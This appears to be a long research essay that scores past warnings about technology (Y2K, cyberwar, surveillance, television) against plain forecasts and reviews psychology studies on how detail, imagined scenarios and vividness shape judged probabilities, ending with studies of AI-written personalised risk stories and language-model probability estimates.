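Arthur Miller's warning about the National Data Center got no mark, because public criticism like his stopped the center. Other warnings may look wrong only because people acted on them, and marking them 0 would penalize the writers for helping to prevent harm.

### Warnings that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action that people's reactions to a public prediction may change what happens. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Socialist campaigning helped workers organize and bargain together, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm it describes is a self-defeating forecast.

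This excuse is easy to abuse. If every quiet outcome can be credited to the warning, no warning can ever be wrong. Three tests help to separate prevented harms from harms that were never coming:

1. Did places that ignored the warning fare worse than places that acted on it?
2. Did the response act on the cause that the story named, and did it come early enough to matter?
3. Were there near misses, such as small failures where precautions were late or incomplete?

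A warning can pass one test and fail another, and the millennium bug did exactly that.

### The millennium bug

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so on January 1, 2000, many programs would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts and delivery dates, or stop working. Edward Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, wrote the bestseller *Time Bomb 2000* with his daughter Jennifer to help families prepare for failures lasting days, a month, a year or a decade. By 1999 he expected a year of disruption followed by a decade of depression. Gary North, a Christian writer who ran a popular website on the subject, predicted that most of the world's mainframes would shut down or produce bad data at midnight, and that tens of millions of embedded chips would shut down the machinery they controlled.

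Others were less sure. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the problem, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The following March, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions*, his committee called talk of the death of civilization greatly exaggerated but said that serious disruption was possible without more work. Three weeks before the date, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) gave reasons not to panic. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had examined systems across the university, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges resembled small and medium-sized businesses. He complained that many organizations had spent heavily on the problem but would not share what they had found.

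According to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion worldwide preparing for Y2K, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong, and Peter Bowditch, an Australian sceptic who watched his government's alert line from midnight, said that this amazed even him.

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed failures including delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, faults in several towns' emergency phone lines, a weakened spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. A New York man was charged a $91,000 late fee on a video rental. There were certainly more faults than were reported, because organizations had no reason to publicize them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany,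 reported no incidents to the official international center, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

The main argument against the view that preparation prevented serious Y2K harm is that countries that prepared little did about as well as those that prepared a great deal. Sceptics pointed to Italy and Paraguay, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds South Korea and Russia. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on preparation was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. He also pointed to 1999 as an early sign, since computers were already calculating with dates after 2000 and the research firm Gartner had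 suggested that about 30 percent of failures would come before the new year. In *Y2K*, he recalls that as 1999 passed without serious incidents, some sceptics predicted a non-event even for schools, businesses and countries that had done little, because they thought most organizations could simply fix faults as they appeared.

Defenders of the spending had several replies:

- **Fewer connected systems.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. It said that this also applied to Russia and eastern Europe.
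- **Shared fixes.** A company that ran American software could install the corrected version without paying for the work that had gone into it. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had prepared their host countries more than analysts realized, and that late starters had copied the leaders' methods in the last two months of 1999.
- **Misleading figures.** Sceptics said that Italy's government had spent only £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported that this covered only the running costs of its coordinating body.
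- **Stopgaps.** Many organizations abroad turned their computers' clocks back, which kept systems running but left a permanent repair for later.

Poor information made the comparison between countries less reliable. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* quotes John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, admitting that the Pentagon may have wrongly assumed other countries did business the way Americans did.

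These replies explain part of the gap, but they also weaken the forecasts of collapse. If a country could avoid disaster by copying other people's repairs for two months, it was much easier to avoid than Yourdon and North had said. Low dependence on computers is also a poor explanation for the outcomes in Italy and South Korea, which were industrial economies.

The evidence on embedded chips is worse for North. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, so the projections were 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. Repairs are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

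The millennium bug warnings therefore pass the second test, because programmers repaired the exact fault the forecasters had named. They do badly on the first, and the near misses were mostly billing errors and short outages. Repairs probably prevented a great many such faults, some of them expensive, but it is very unlikely that they prevented a depression, so the forecasts overstated the harm.

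The Senate committee judged the spending justified because in 1998 the risks of doing nothing looked too serious to accept. The committee had promoted the effort and so had reason to defend it, but a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger later turns out to have been small.

### Did anyone prevent the other harms?

Among the earlier cases, an allowance for prevention is easiest to justify for the warnings of cyber catastrophe. Governments and companies have responded to the cause named in the warnings by spending heavily on protecting their networks. There have also been near misses, such as the hidden Chinese access to American infrastructure and the attack on Polish energy sites that cut nobody's power. But Russian hackers got into Ukraine's grid twice, and the blackouts lasted only hours. The 0s for Clarke and Knake's worst events are probably fair, although a cautious marker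 could call them unsettled.

The other cases do worse:

- **Television violence.** American murder rates fell before any version of Centerwall's remedy became compulsory.
- **MySpace predators.** Publicity may have made teenagers warier and so reduced unwanted approaches, but abductions through profiles were already missing from the arrest records at the height of the alarm.
- **The end of the newspaper.** Digital subscriptions kept the New York Times going, and they did not address the copying that *EPIC 2014* warned about.
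- **The social credit score.** China had never planned the single score, so foreign critics cannot have stopped it.

Miller's data center is different because the response clearly stopped what he warned about. The nearest comparison is Denmark, which has kept a central register with a number for every resident since 1968 and where researchers can link records on health, schooling and income. Denmark remains a democracy with independent courts, which counts somewhat against the idea that such a system must become an instrument of control, though one small country cannot show what would have happened in the United States under Richard Nixon.

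### The combined marks

The tables for television, the internet, social media and surveillance contain 50 claims. Six were unsettled at the forecast's own date and five are unsettled today. The rest give these totals:

| Component | Claims marked (own date / 2026) | Marks at own date | Marks for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 6 / 7 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Size | 12 / 12 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
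| Mechanism | 18 / 18 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Capability | 8 / 8 | 2 of 16 (13%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| **Total** | **44 / 45** | **27 of 88 (31%)** | **38 of 90 (42%)** |

Forecasters were most accurate about how widely people would use a technology. Some of those claims were easy to get right, though, such as Marie Winn's claim that television took time from play and reading.

Capability surprisingly comes last, even though Wise and Arb both found that people predict technologies better than their effects. This is because seven of the eight capability claims come from *Cyber War*, and five of those are separate disasters in the same imagined attack. Treating the five as one claim would raise capability to 4 of 8 for 2026, ahead of mechanism and size. The table is therefore not evidence that forecasters are bad at judging what technology can do.

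The low score for mechanism is better supported, because it rests on 18 claims from all four cases. Only one earned full marks at either date. That was Rachel Botsman's claim that people on Chinese blacklists could not fly, which was already true when she wrote it. Most of the others were partly right, like the claim that television makes children more aggressive, or wrong, like the claim that online predators usually posed as children. Laws based on these stories would often have targeted the wrong thing.

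Counting claims that came true late as right raises the total from 31 to 42 percent. Eight claims got better marks after their predicted dates, and a ninth, about foreign hackers in the American grid, moved from unsettled to partly right. Only two went from wrong to fully right: Miller's claim that people would get most of their knowledge through networked computers, and *EPIC 2014*'s claim that computers would write a different news story for each reader. The gain came almost entirely from surveillance, which rose from 17 to 42 percent, and the internet, which rose from 19 to 37 percent. The television score could not rise because its claims got the same mark in both counts.

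How hard a claim was to foresee mattered a great deal:

| Difficulty | Marks at own date | Marks for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 3 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |
| 4 | 2 of 30 (7%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

No claim had a difficulty of 5. Hindsight may explain some of this pattern, since a marker who knows that something happened may think it was easy to foresee. But the drop at difficulty 4 is steep, and the claims at that level include most of the details that made the stories frightening, such as colliding airliners and 10,000 extra murders a year.

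Other reasonable choices do not change the total much. Including Alan Westin's story about Roger Smith would bring it to 27 of 100 at the forecasts' own dates and 44 of 100 today. Dropping *EPIC 2014* as satire leaves the figure for the forecasts' own dates at 31 percent and lowers today's to 39 percent. The most generous allowance for prevention would treat six of the *Cyber War* claims as unsettled (the five disasters with no known case and the several thousand deaths), giving 36 percent at the forecasts' own dates and 49 percent today.

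Of the 45 claims marked for 2026, nine were right, 16 were wrong and 20 were partly right. The share that were right depends heavily on how the partly right claims are counted, ranging from 20 percent if they all count as wrong to 64 percent if they all count as right.

### How little 45 claims can prove

Without the partial marks, nine out of 25 claims were right, or 36 percent. With so few claims, that share could be far from the true rate by chance. If the claims were independent draws from a large set of similar warnings, the 95 percent range for the true rate would run from about 20 to 55 percent. One more correct claim would make the count 10 out of 25, with a range of roughly 23 to 59 percent. That range is consistent with only a quarter of such warnings coming true, or with more than half.

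Even this range is too narrow, because the claims are not independent. The 25 claims come from only 11 stories or alarms, and 11 of the claims come from *Cyber War* and *EPIC 2014*. A single attack like the one in *Cyber War* could make six wrong claims right and raise the share of right claims from 36 to 60 percent. If the 25 claims gave only as much evidence as 11 independent ones, the range would be about 15 to 65 percent.

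The differences between components are even less reliable. Use has seven marked claims, so changing two verdicts could move its score by more than 25 percentage points.

### Plainer forecasts

For comparison, several people have checked large collections of forecasts that had no frightening story attached, and mostly found that between a third and a half were right.

Arb's study of science-fiction writers is the closest match in method, because it used the same marking scales. According to Karnofsky, Arthur C. Clarke, who made by far the most predictions, got 129 right out of the 277 that Arb could judge right or wrong. Adding Asimov and Heinlein brings the total to 171 of 389, or 44 percent. Karnofsky thought the three writers' record was mediocre but far from hopeless. On predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Clarke got 14 of 24 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. The warnings got 2 of 15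 fully right at that level, even counting harms that arrived late, which is much closer to Heinlein's record than to Clarke's.

The most famous professional forecast is *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge them in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). They judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication right, but no more than 50 percent in any other field. They gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and low marks to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

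In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) puts the share of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts that came true at about 45 percent. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected that share to come true, though he admits that the wording is ambiguous. If they gave every innovation a 90 percent chance, their Brier score was (0.9 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.45. Giving every innovation a 50 percent chance would have produced a better score of 0.25.

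*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the broadest study. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned it from Bryce Space and Technology. Carie Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435 of them, of which 152, or 35 percent, succeeded. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time span it covered. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

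Mullins also found that forecasts extending numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, against 30 percent for those built on games and scenarios, the method nearest to storytelling. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But more than half of the scenario forecasts came from a single report, *Facing the Future*, and the methods were used on different subjects. Economic forecasts, which had the lowest success rate, at 18 percent, relied heavily on scenarios.

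Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, whereas the surveillance warnings were nearly always too early. But she measured timing by the error in years, so this comparison leaves out forecasts of events that never happened, including some of the most premature ones.

Scores from amateur audits vary far more widely. The programmer Dan Luu checked futurists from Wikipedia's list and found that Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Kurzweil's own tally was 86 percent, and earlier independent assessments also scored him far higher than Luu did. The markers did not all mark the same predictions, but differences this large suggest that scores depend at least as much on the marker's strictness as on the forecaster's foresight. Luu also added, from memory,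 forecasters with better records, which he concedes could bias the comparison. In his view, the good forecasters knew their fields deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied one big idea to everything.

Around 2000, the journalist Gavin Edwards graded nine futurists in *Welcome to the Future*. He was lenient, crediting H. G. Wells with predicting the atomic bomb because Wells had described a gas that made land uninhabitable. Scores ranged from 19 to 75 percent. The lowest went to a list whose editors had apparently ignored how likely the predictions were. Edwards suggested that plausible-sounding statements picked at random would be right about 20 percent of the time.

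| Forecasts | Right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the four cases, own date | 7 of 31 (23%) | Happened by the date; partial marks left out |
| Warnings in the four cases, 2026 | 9 of 25 (36%) | Happened by now; partial marks left out |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, from Karnofsky | 171 of 389 (44%) | Looks correct now; near misses left out |
| Kahn and Wiener, from Muehlhauser | About 45 of 100 | Good average rating from eight judges |
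| Long-range reports, from Mullins | 152 of 435 (35%) | Happened within 30 percent of the time span |
| Kurzweil, from Luu | 7% | One strict marker |

On these figures, the warnings look somewhat worse than plain forecasts when judged at their own dates, and roughly similar when judged today. The comparison is too rough to support either conclusion.

The marks are hard to add up partly because the forecasts cover different lengths of time. Arb predicted at least 30 years ahead, Pence two years ahead, and Clarke and Knake described an attack that was possible at once. Two years leaves little time for a predicted event to happen, while a forecaster looking 30 years ahead has little current evidence to go on. Mullins found almost the same success rate at 10 years as beyond 20, but her forecasters may have chosen easier questions when they looked further ahead.

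The larger obstacle is that forecasts differ in difficulty. Mullins's collection includes the easy forecast that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000, which nobody would write a warning about. Accuracy also varies by subject. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes a review in which the share of correct forecasts ranged from 18 percent for housing technology to 78 percent for new materials, so a collection's score depends heavily on its mix of topics.

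Muehlhauser warned readers against drawing major conclusions from the study his employer had commissioned. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd verdicts. He was also unconvinced by the study's estimate that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time. Mullins reported that every method beat guessing, but her test could only detect methods that did worse than guessing. Expert judgment scored 17 percent, which was below the estimate for guessing.

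### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare vivid warnings and plain forecasts about the same technology, made in the same year and covering the same period. One group would remove the storytelling from both and turn them into claims with written criteria. A second group would mark the claims without knowing which kind of text each came from.

The test would also need a baseline, which is what a simple method would have predicted at the time. For forecasts of numbers, the baseline could be the existing trend, which would have made Centerwall's correct forecast about South African homicide look much less impressive. For forecasts of events, it could be a poll of informed people taken when the forecast was made. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used random guessing as a baseline in his studies of political forecasting. His questions listed every possible outcome, such as whether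 a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so he knew that a random guesser would be right a third of the time.

If the forecasts stated probabilities, the markers could measure calibration as well as the share of hits. The test would need about 375 independent claims of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between a 35 percent and a 45 percent success rate, and more if several claims came from the same story.

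Open Philanthropy's ideal is an experiment that collects new forecasts and checks them at least ten years later. A quicker version could start with Elon University's database of early-1990s predictions, but someone would first have to classify each prediction as a warning or a hope, and as a story or a plain statement, and find out what informed people expected at the time.

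## What vividness and added detail do to people's probabilities

The most striking details in the four cases were also the least accurate, but they may still have made the stories more convincing to readers. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1970s, mostly with short stories about strangers, illnesses and wars.

Most famous warnings are both detailed and vivid, which can affect readers in different ways. Detail adds an event or a cause to a forecast. By the conjunction rule, this can never make the forecast more likely to come true, but it can make it seem more likely. Vividness, such as strong language or a picture, changes how an author presents a forecast without changing what it claims, and may make the danger more memorable or frightening. The forecast "Hackers black out Chicago" becomes more detailed if it adds that the hackers first bribe an engineer, and more vivid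 if the author tells it through one nurse's night shift.

Some of the experiments have people estimate a probability, while others measure how worried they are, how close a danger feels or which policies they support. A story could change any of those feelings and opinions without changing the reader's forecast.

### Causes that make an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman invented a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist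 than a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match.

The error was hard to remove. When the plain option became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller more likely. When asked which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent still made the error.

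A plausible cause has the same effect as a matching stereotype. In another experiment, 58 percent of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack were those of two unrelated men, only 29 percent made the error. Other students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. Among those whose list included the finding that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Among those whose list added that he had done so "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50 percent did.

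Warnings about technology usually explain how the harm would come about, and the experiments suggest that such explanations are what make a story persuasive. In the four cases, most of the explanations were wrong or only partly right.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts, asking 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the probability of several events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Each person saw either the outcome alone or the outcome with a cause.

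| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30 percent | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

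The forecasters thought an invasion of Poland followed by a rupture was more than three times as probable as a rupture when the invasion wasn't mentioned, although many of them used scenarios in their work. The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that they had no reason to take the shorter version to mean a rupture without an invasion, because nobody saw both versions. Their answers would have been consistent if they had read it that way.

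The effect was large as a ratio but small in percentage points, since the estimated probability of even the Polish story was below half a percent. The experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth. Forecasters who saw only the rupture may not have thought of Poland, and the Polish story may have reminded the other group of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people may overestimate events that fit a good story, underestimate those that do not, or both. They also warned that they had designed their problems to produce the error, so their percentages do not show how common it is in everyday life.

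### What people mean by "probable"

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory, and he accused researchers of ignoring the difference between a single case and a relative frequency. Some statisticians apply probability only to events that can repeat, so for them the question about Linda has no correct answer. But that view would also rule out most forecasts of technological harm, since each concerns a future that will happen only once.

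A more practical objection is that "probable" can also mean plausible or conceivable in everyday language, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) pointed out in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*. One dictionary they consulted lists "credible", as in "a credible story", among the meanings of "likely". The experimenters had described Linda at length, so participants reasonably assumed the description mattered and looked for a meaning of "probable" that made use of it.

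To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual error. The students then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke little German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Another 20 students instead estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, and none of them made the error. Tversky and Kahneman had similarly found that, on a survey question about heart attacks, the share of students making the error fell from 65 to 25 percent when they estimated a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage.

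People reading "probable" as "plausible" cannot explain all of these results. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die. The instructions did not mention probability. Yet 65 percent of those who played for real money picked a sequence that contained one of the others in full, and so could never win when the shorter one lost. People also gave their answers about floods and Poland as percentages, which left less room for that misreading.

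Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students could also compare the descriptions side by side, which makes it easier to notice that one includes another. People reading a warning usually see only one version of the future. Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig therefore agreed to test the effect together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and to have each person judge only one of the key descriptions. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) asked some participants how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and others how many were bank tellers and feminists.

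Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as two groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison with 1,032 people recruited online.

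| Average answer, out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, with one unrelated item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with no other items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with five other items to rank first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, with no other items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

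Asking for counts did not remove the effect in any of the four tests. Hertwig's wording removed it once, when people judged only one item, but the much larger replication with the same setup found no difference between the two wordings. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, had already criticized the theory behind the argument from ambiguity.

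The replication also asked about James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. People estimated that 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15 were Republicans and artists, so the added detail did not raise the estimate. This is possibly because "artist" fits James less well than "feminist" fits Linda. People thought 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 men like James were artists. Added detail probably makes a warning most believable when it matches what readers already believe about the technology or the people behind it.

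### Listing the ways something could happen

"A blackout" and "a blackout caused by hackers, a storm, a broken transformer or anything else" describe the same event, so they must have the same probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people still tend to judge the longer description more probable. In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and naming a possibility reminds people of it or makes it stand out. Listing the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability.

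*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They read about a young woman with abdominal pain who had exactly one illness. Half gave probabilities for two named illnesses and for "none of the above", which received 50 percent on average. The other half were also given three more named illnesses, and those three plus "none of the above" received 69 percent. The longer list cut the estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 31 to 16 percent.

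The researchers also described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv. Each doctor judged one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the probabilities should total 100 percent. Scaling them down to fit would cut the chance of living more than ten years from 69 to 42 percent. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages totaled 99 percent. The excess therefore came from leaving several alternatives unnamed, not from a general habit of exaggerating whatever the question asks about.

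Readers of a catastrophe story are in much the same position as the Tel Aviv doctors, because the story describes one future in detail and leaves the others unspecified. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended describing the alternatives in the same detail. A warning about hackers would then also describe an attack that fails, an attack that causes a short outage, and a future with no attack.

Naming more possibilities can improve an estimate, as it would have if the Stanford doctors had simply forgotten appendicitis. But in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that naming unusual examples of a category could make people judge the category less probable. A warning that opens with the most unusual way a disaster could happen might therefore make the disaster seem less likely.

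### Imagining an event

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely, even without new information. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him better chances than those who imagined a Ford victory did. A second experiment, on a college football team's coming season, had a similar result.

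In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined events such as being arrested or winning a contest thought those events were more likely to happen to them. The researchers then went door to door in Arizona offering cable television. Of the residents who had imagined themselves enjoying it, 47 percent later subscribed, compared with 20 percent of those who had only heard about its benefits. The subscriptions show that imagining changed what people did, but not that it changed a forecast, since picturing cable television may have made people want it.

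Trying to imagine a danger may also make it seem less likely, if the danger is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students that an illness was spreading on campus. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague and unfamiliar symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it.

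In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler concluded that people who imagine or explain an outcome become more confident in it because they temporarily treat it as true. That affects how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they interpret it. Some of the added confidence remains afterwards, though considering a different outcome can reduce it. His account could explain why a long story would shift people's probabilities more than a single sentence, since readers have to accept its early events to follow the later ones.

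### Experts who work through scenarios

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes scenario exercises that Philip Tetlock gave to people he had already studied as political forecasters. He asked them about the possible futures of countries such as Canada and Japan, then had them work through more detailed versions of each. Planners often recommend such exercises to open people's minds.

Tetlock divided his forecasters into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. The foxes had the better forecasting record, but the scenarios changed their probabilities more. They found something plausible in many futures and raised the probability of each without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 percent. The hedgehogs changed their probabilities less, mainly because they dismissed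 scenarios that did not fit their theory.

Tetlock's finding makes it risky to judge a frightening scenario by whether it persuades open-minded people. An open-minded reader may be right to take the scenario seriously but still overestimate its probability, especially if they haven't worked through any competing scenarios. Working through several scenarios solves this problem only if the reader then makes their probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

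There is similar evidence from business forecasting. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal reported in the *European Journal of Operational Research* (2019) that giving people optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could worsen their forecasts of product demand and their decisions about how much to produce. In a related paper in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* (2019), Goodwin, Önkal and colleagues found contrast effects, in which seeing a best case changed how people judged a worst case, and vice versa. Sales scenarios are far milder than stories of catastrophe, but these results are a reason to doubt that adding a hopeful ending to a frightening story, as *AI 2027* does, leaves readers with balanced probabilities.

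### Vividness alone

The evidence that vividness persuades people by itself is much weaker. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson's *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) reviewed experiments that gave people the same information in dull or colorful language, with or without pictures, or in print or on video. Most found little or no difference in what people came to believe. Individual case histories did often influence people more than statistics, but the two differ in content as well as vividness.

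*The Vividness Effect* (Collins, Taylor and colleagues, 1988) found that colorful messages did not change attitudes more than plain ones, although people expected them to be more persuasive to others. Someone who worries about the effect of a lurid warning on the public may be overestimating it in the same way.

Later reviews have been more favorable to vividness. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness*, pooled the experiments and found that vivid messages were, on average, more persuasive. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, compared anecdotes with statistics across 61 studies. Statistics were more persuasive overall, but anecdotes did better when people were emotionally involved, such as when the threat was severe or concerned their own health. Forecasts of technological catastrophe describe severe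 threats, so stories may be more persuasive than statistics there too.

Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) found in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* that statistics influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Their studies concerned health advice and similar topics. If the pattern also holds for warnings about technology, a vivid story could lead someone to sign a petition without making them think the disaster is much more likely.

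### Personalised stories and AI

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes two experiments with an AI story-writing system. A participant describes their own circumstances, and the system writes the opening of a story in which a policy risk disrupts their life. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggests phrases to accept or ignore. Neither experiment used a story about the dangers of AI. In the first, cuts to science funding meant a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, and in the second, hackers attacked the satellites behind everyday services.

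Some participants instead read a fixed story by an expert, and others used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how far the personalised stories moved people compared with the fixed ones, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Participants | Felt closeness of the risk | Support for policies against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 1,007 | +0.36 | +0.16 |
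| Attack on satellites | 894 | +0.38 | +0.54 |

The closeness measure included questions such as whether people could imagine the effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but policy support rose more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this may be because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which the news had covered about 30 times as much. The science story had no clear effect on policy support compared with writing about something unrelated.

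The main measures did not include how likely people thought an attack or a funding cut was. The results therefore show that a personalised story can make a danger feel closer and sometimes change which policies people support, but not that it changes their forecasts. The researchers questioned people immediately afterwards, so the effects may have faded later. Because the system combined personal details, an opening scene and shared writing, the experiments cannot show which of them mattered. The fixed story about science described a different event, a girl whose cancer had been cured, so that comparison did not test two versions of the same forecast.

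Extra detail sometimes made the stories less believable. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and criticism. Some participants could picture it easily, while others thought it absurdly long or doubted that funding cuts would cause it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, at 37 percent of substantive criticisms, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Policy support still rose more in that experiment, so the doubts did not cancel the effect.

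Those complaints fit the results for Linda and James. A specific detail makes a story more believable when it seems to belong, but it also gives a skeptical reader something definite to reject. A forecaster who adds an exact date or a named company takes the same risk.

The wording of a scenario can also change the probabilities that language models give. For *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to short scenarios, such as a note that a company's founder had ten years of experience or none. The probabilities for the two versions differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models. This does not prove that either model made a mistake, because a founder's experience is real evidence and there was no true probability to show how large the change should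 have been.

In the same study, five models broke the conjunction rule in 0 to 10 percent of 50 test items, far less often than the students who read about Linda. They did worse when a scenario presented steadily stronger or weaker evidence, and the probability moved the wrong way at some point in 27 to 47 percent of those tests. So a model that obeys the conjunction rule may still give unreliable probabilities for a long story, in which the evidence changes from one event to the next.

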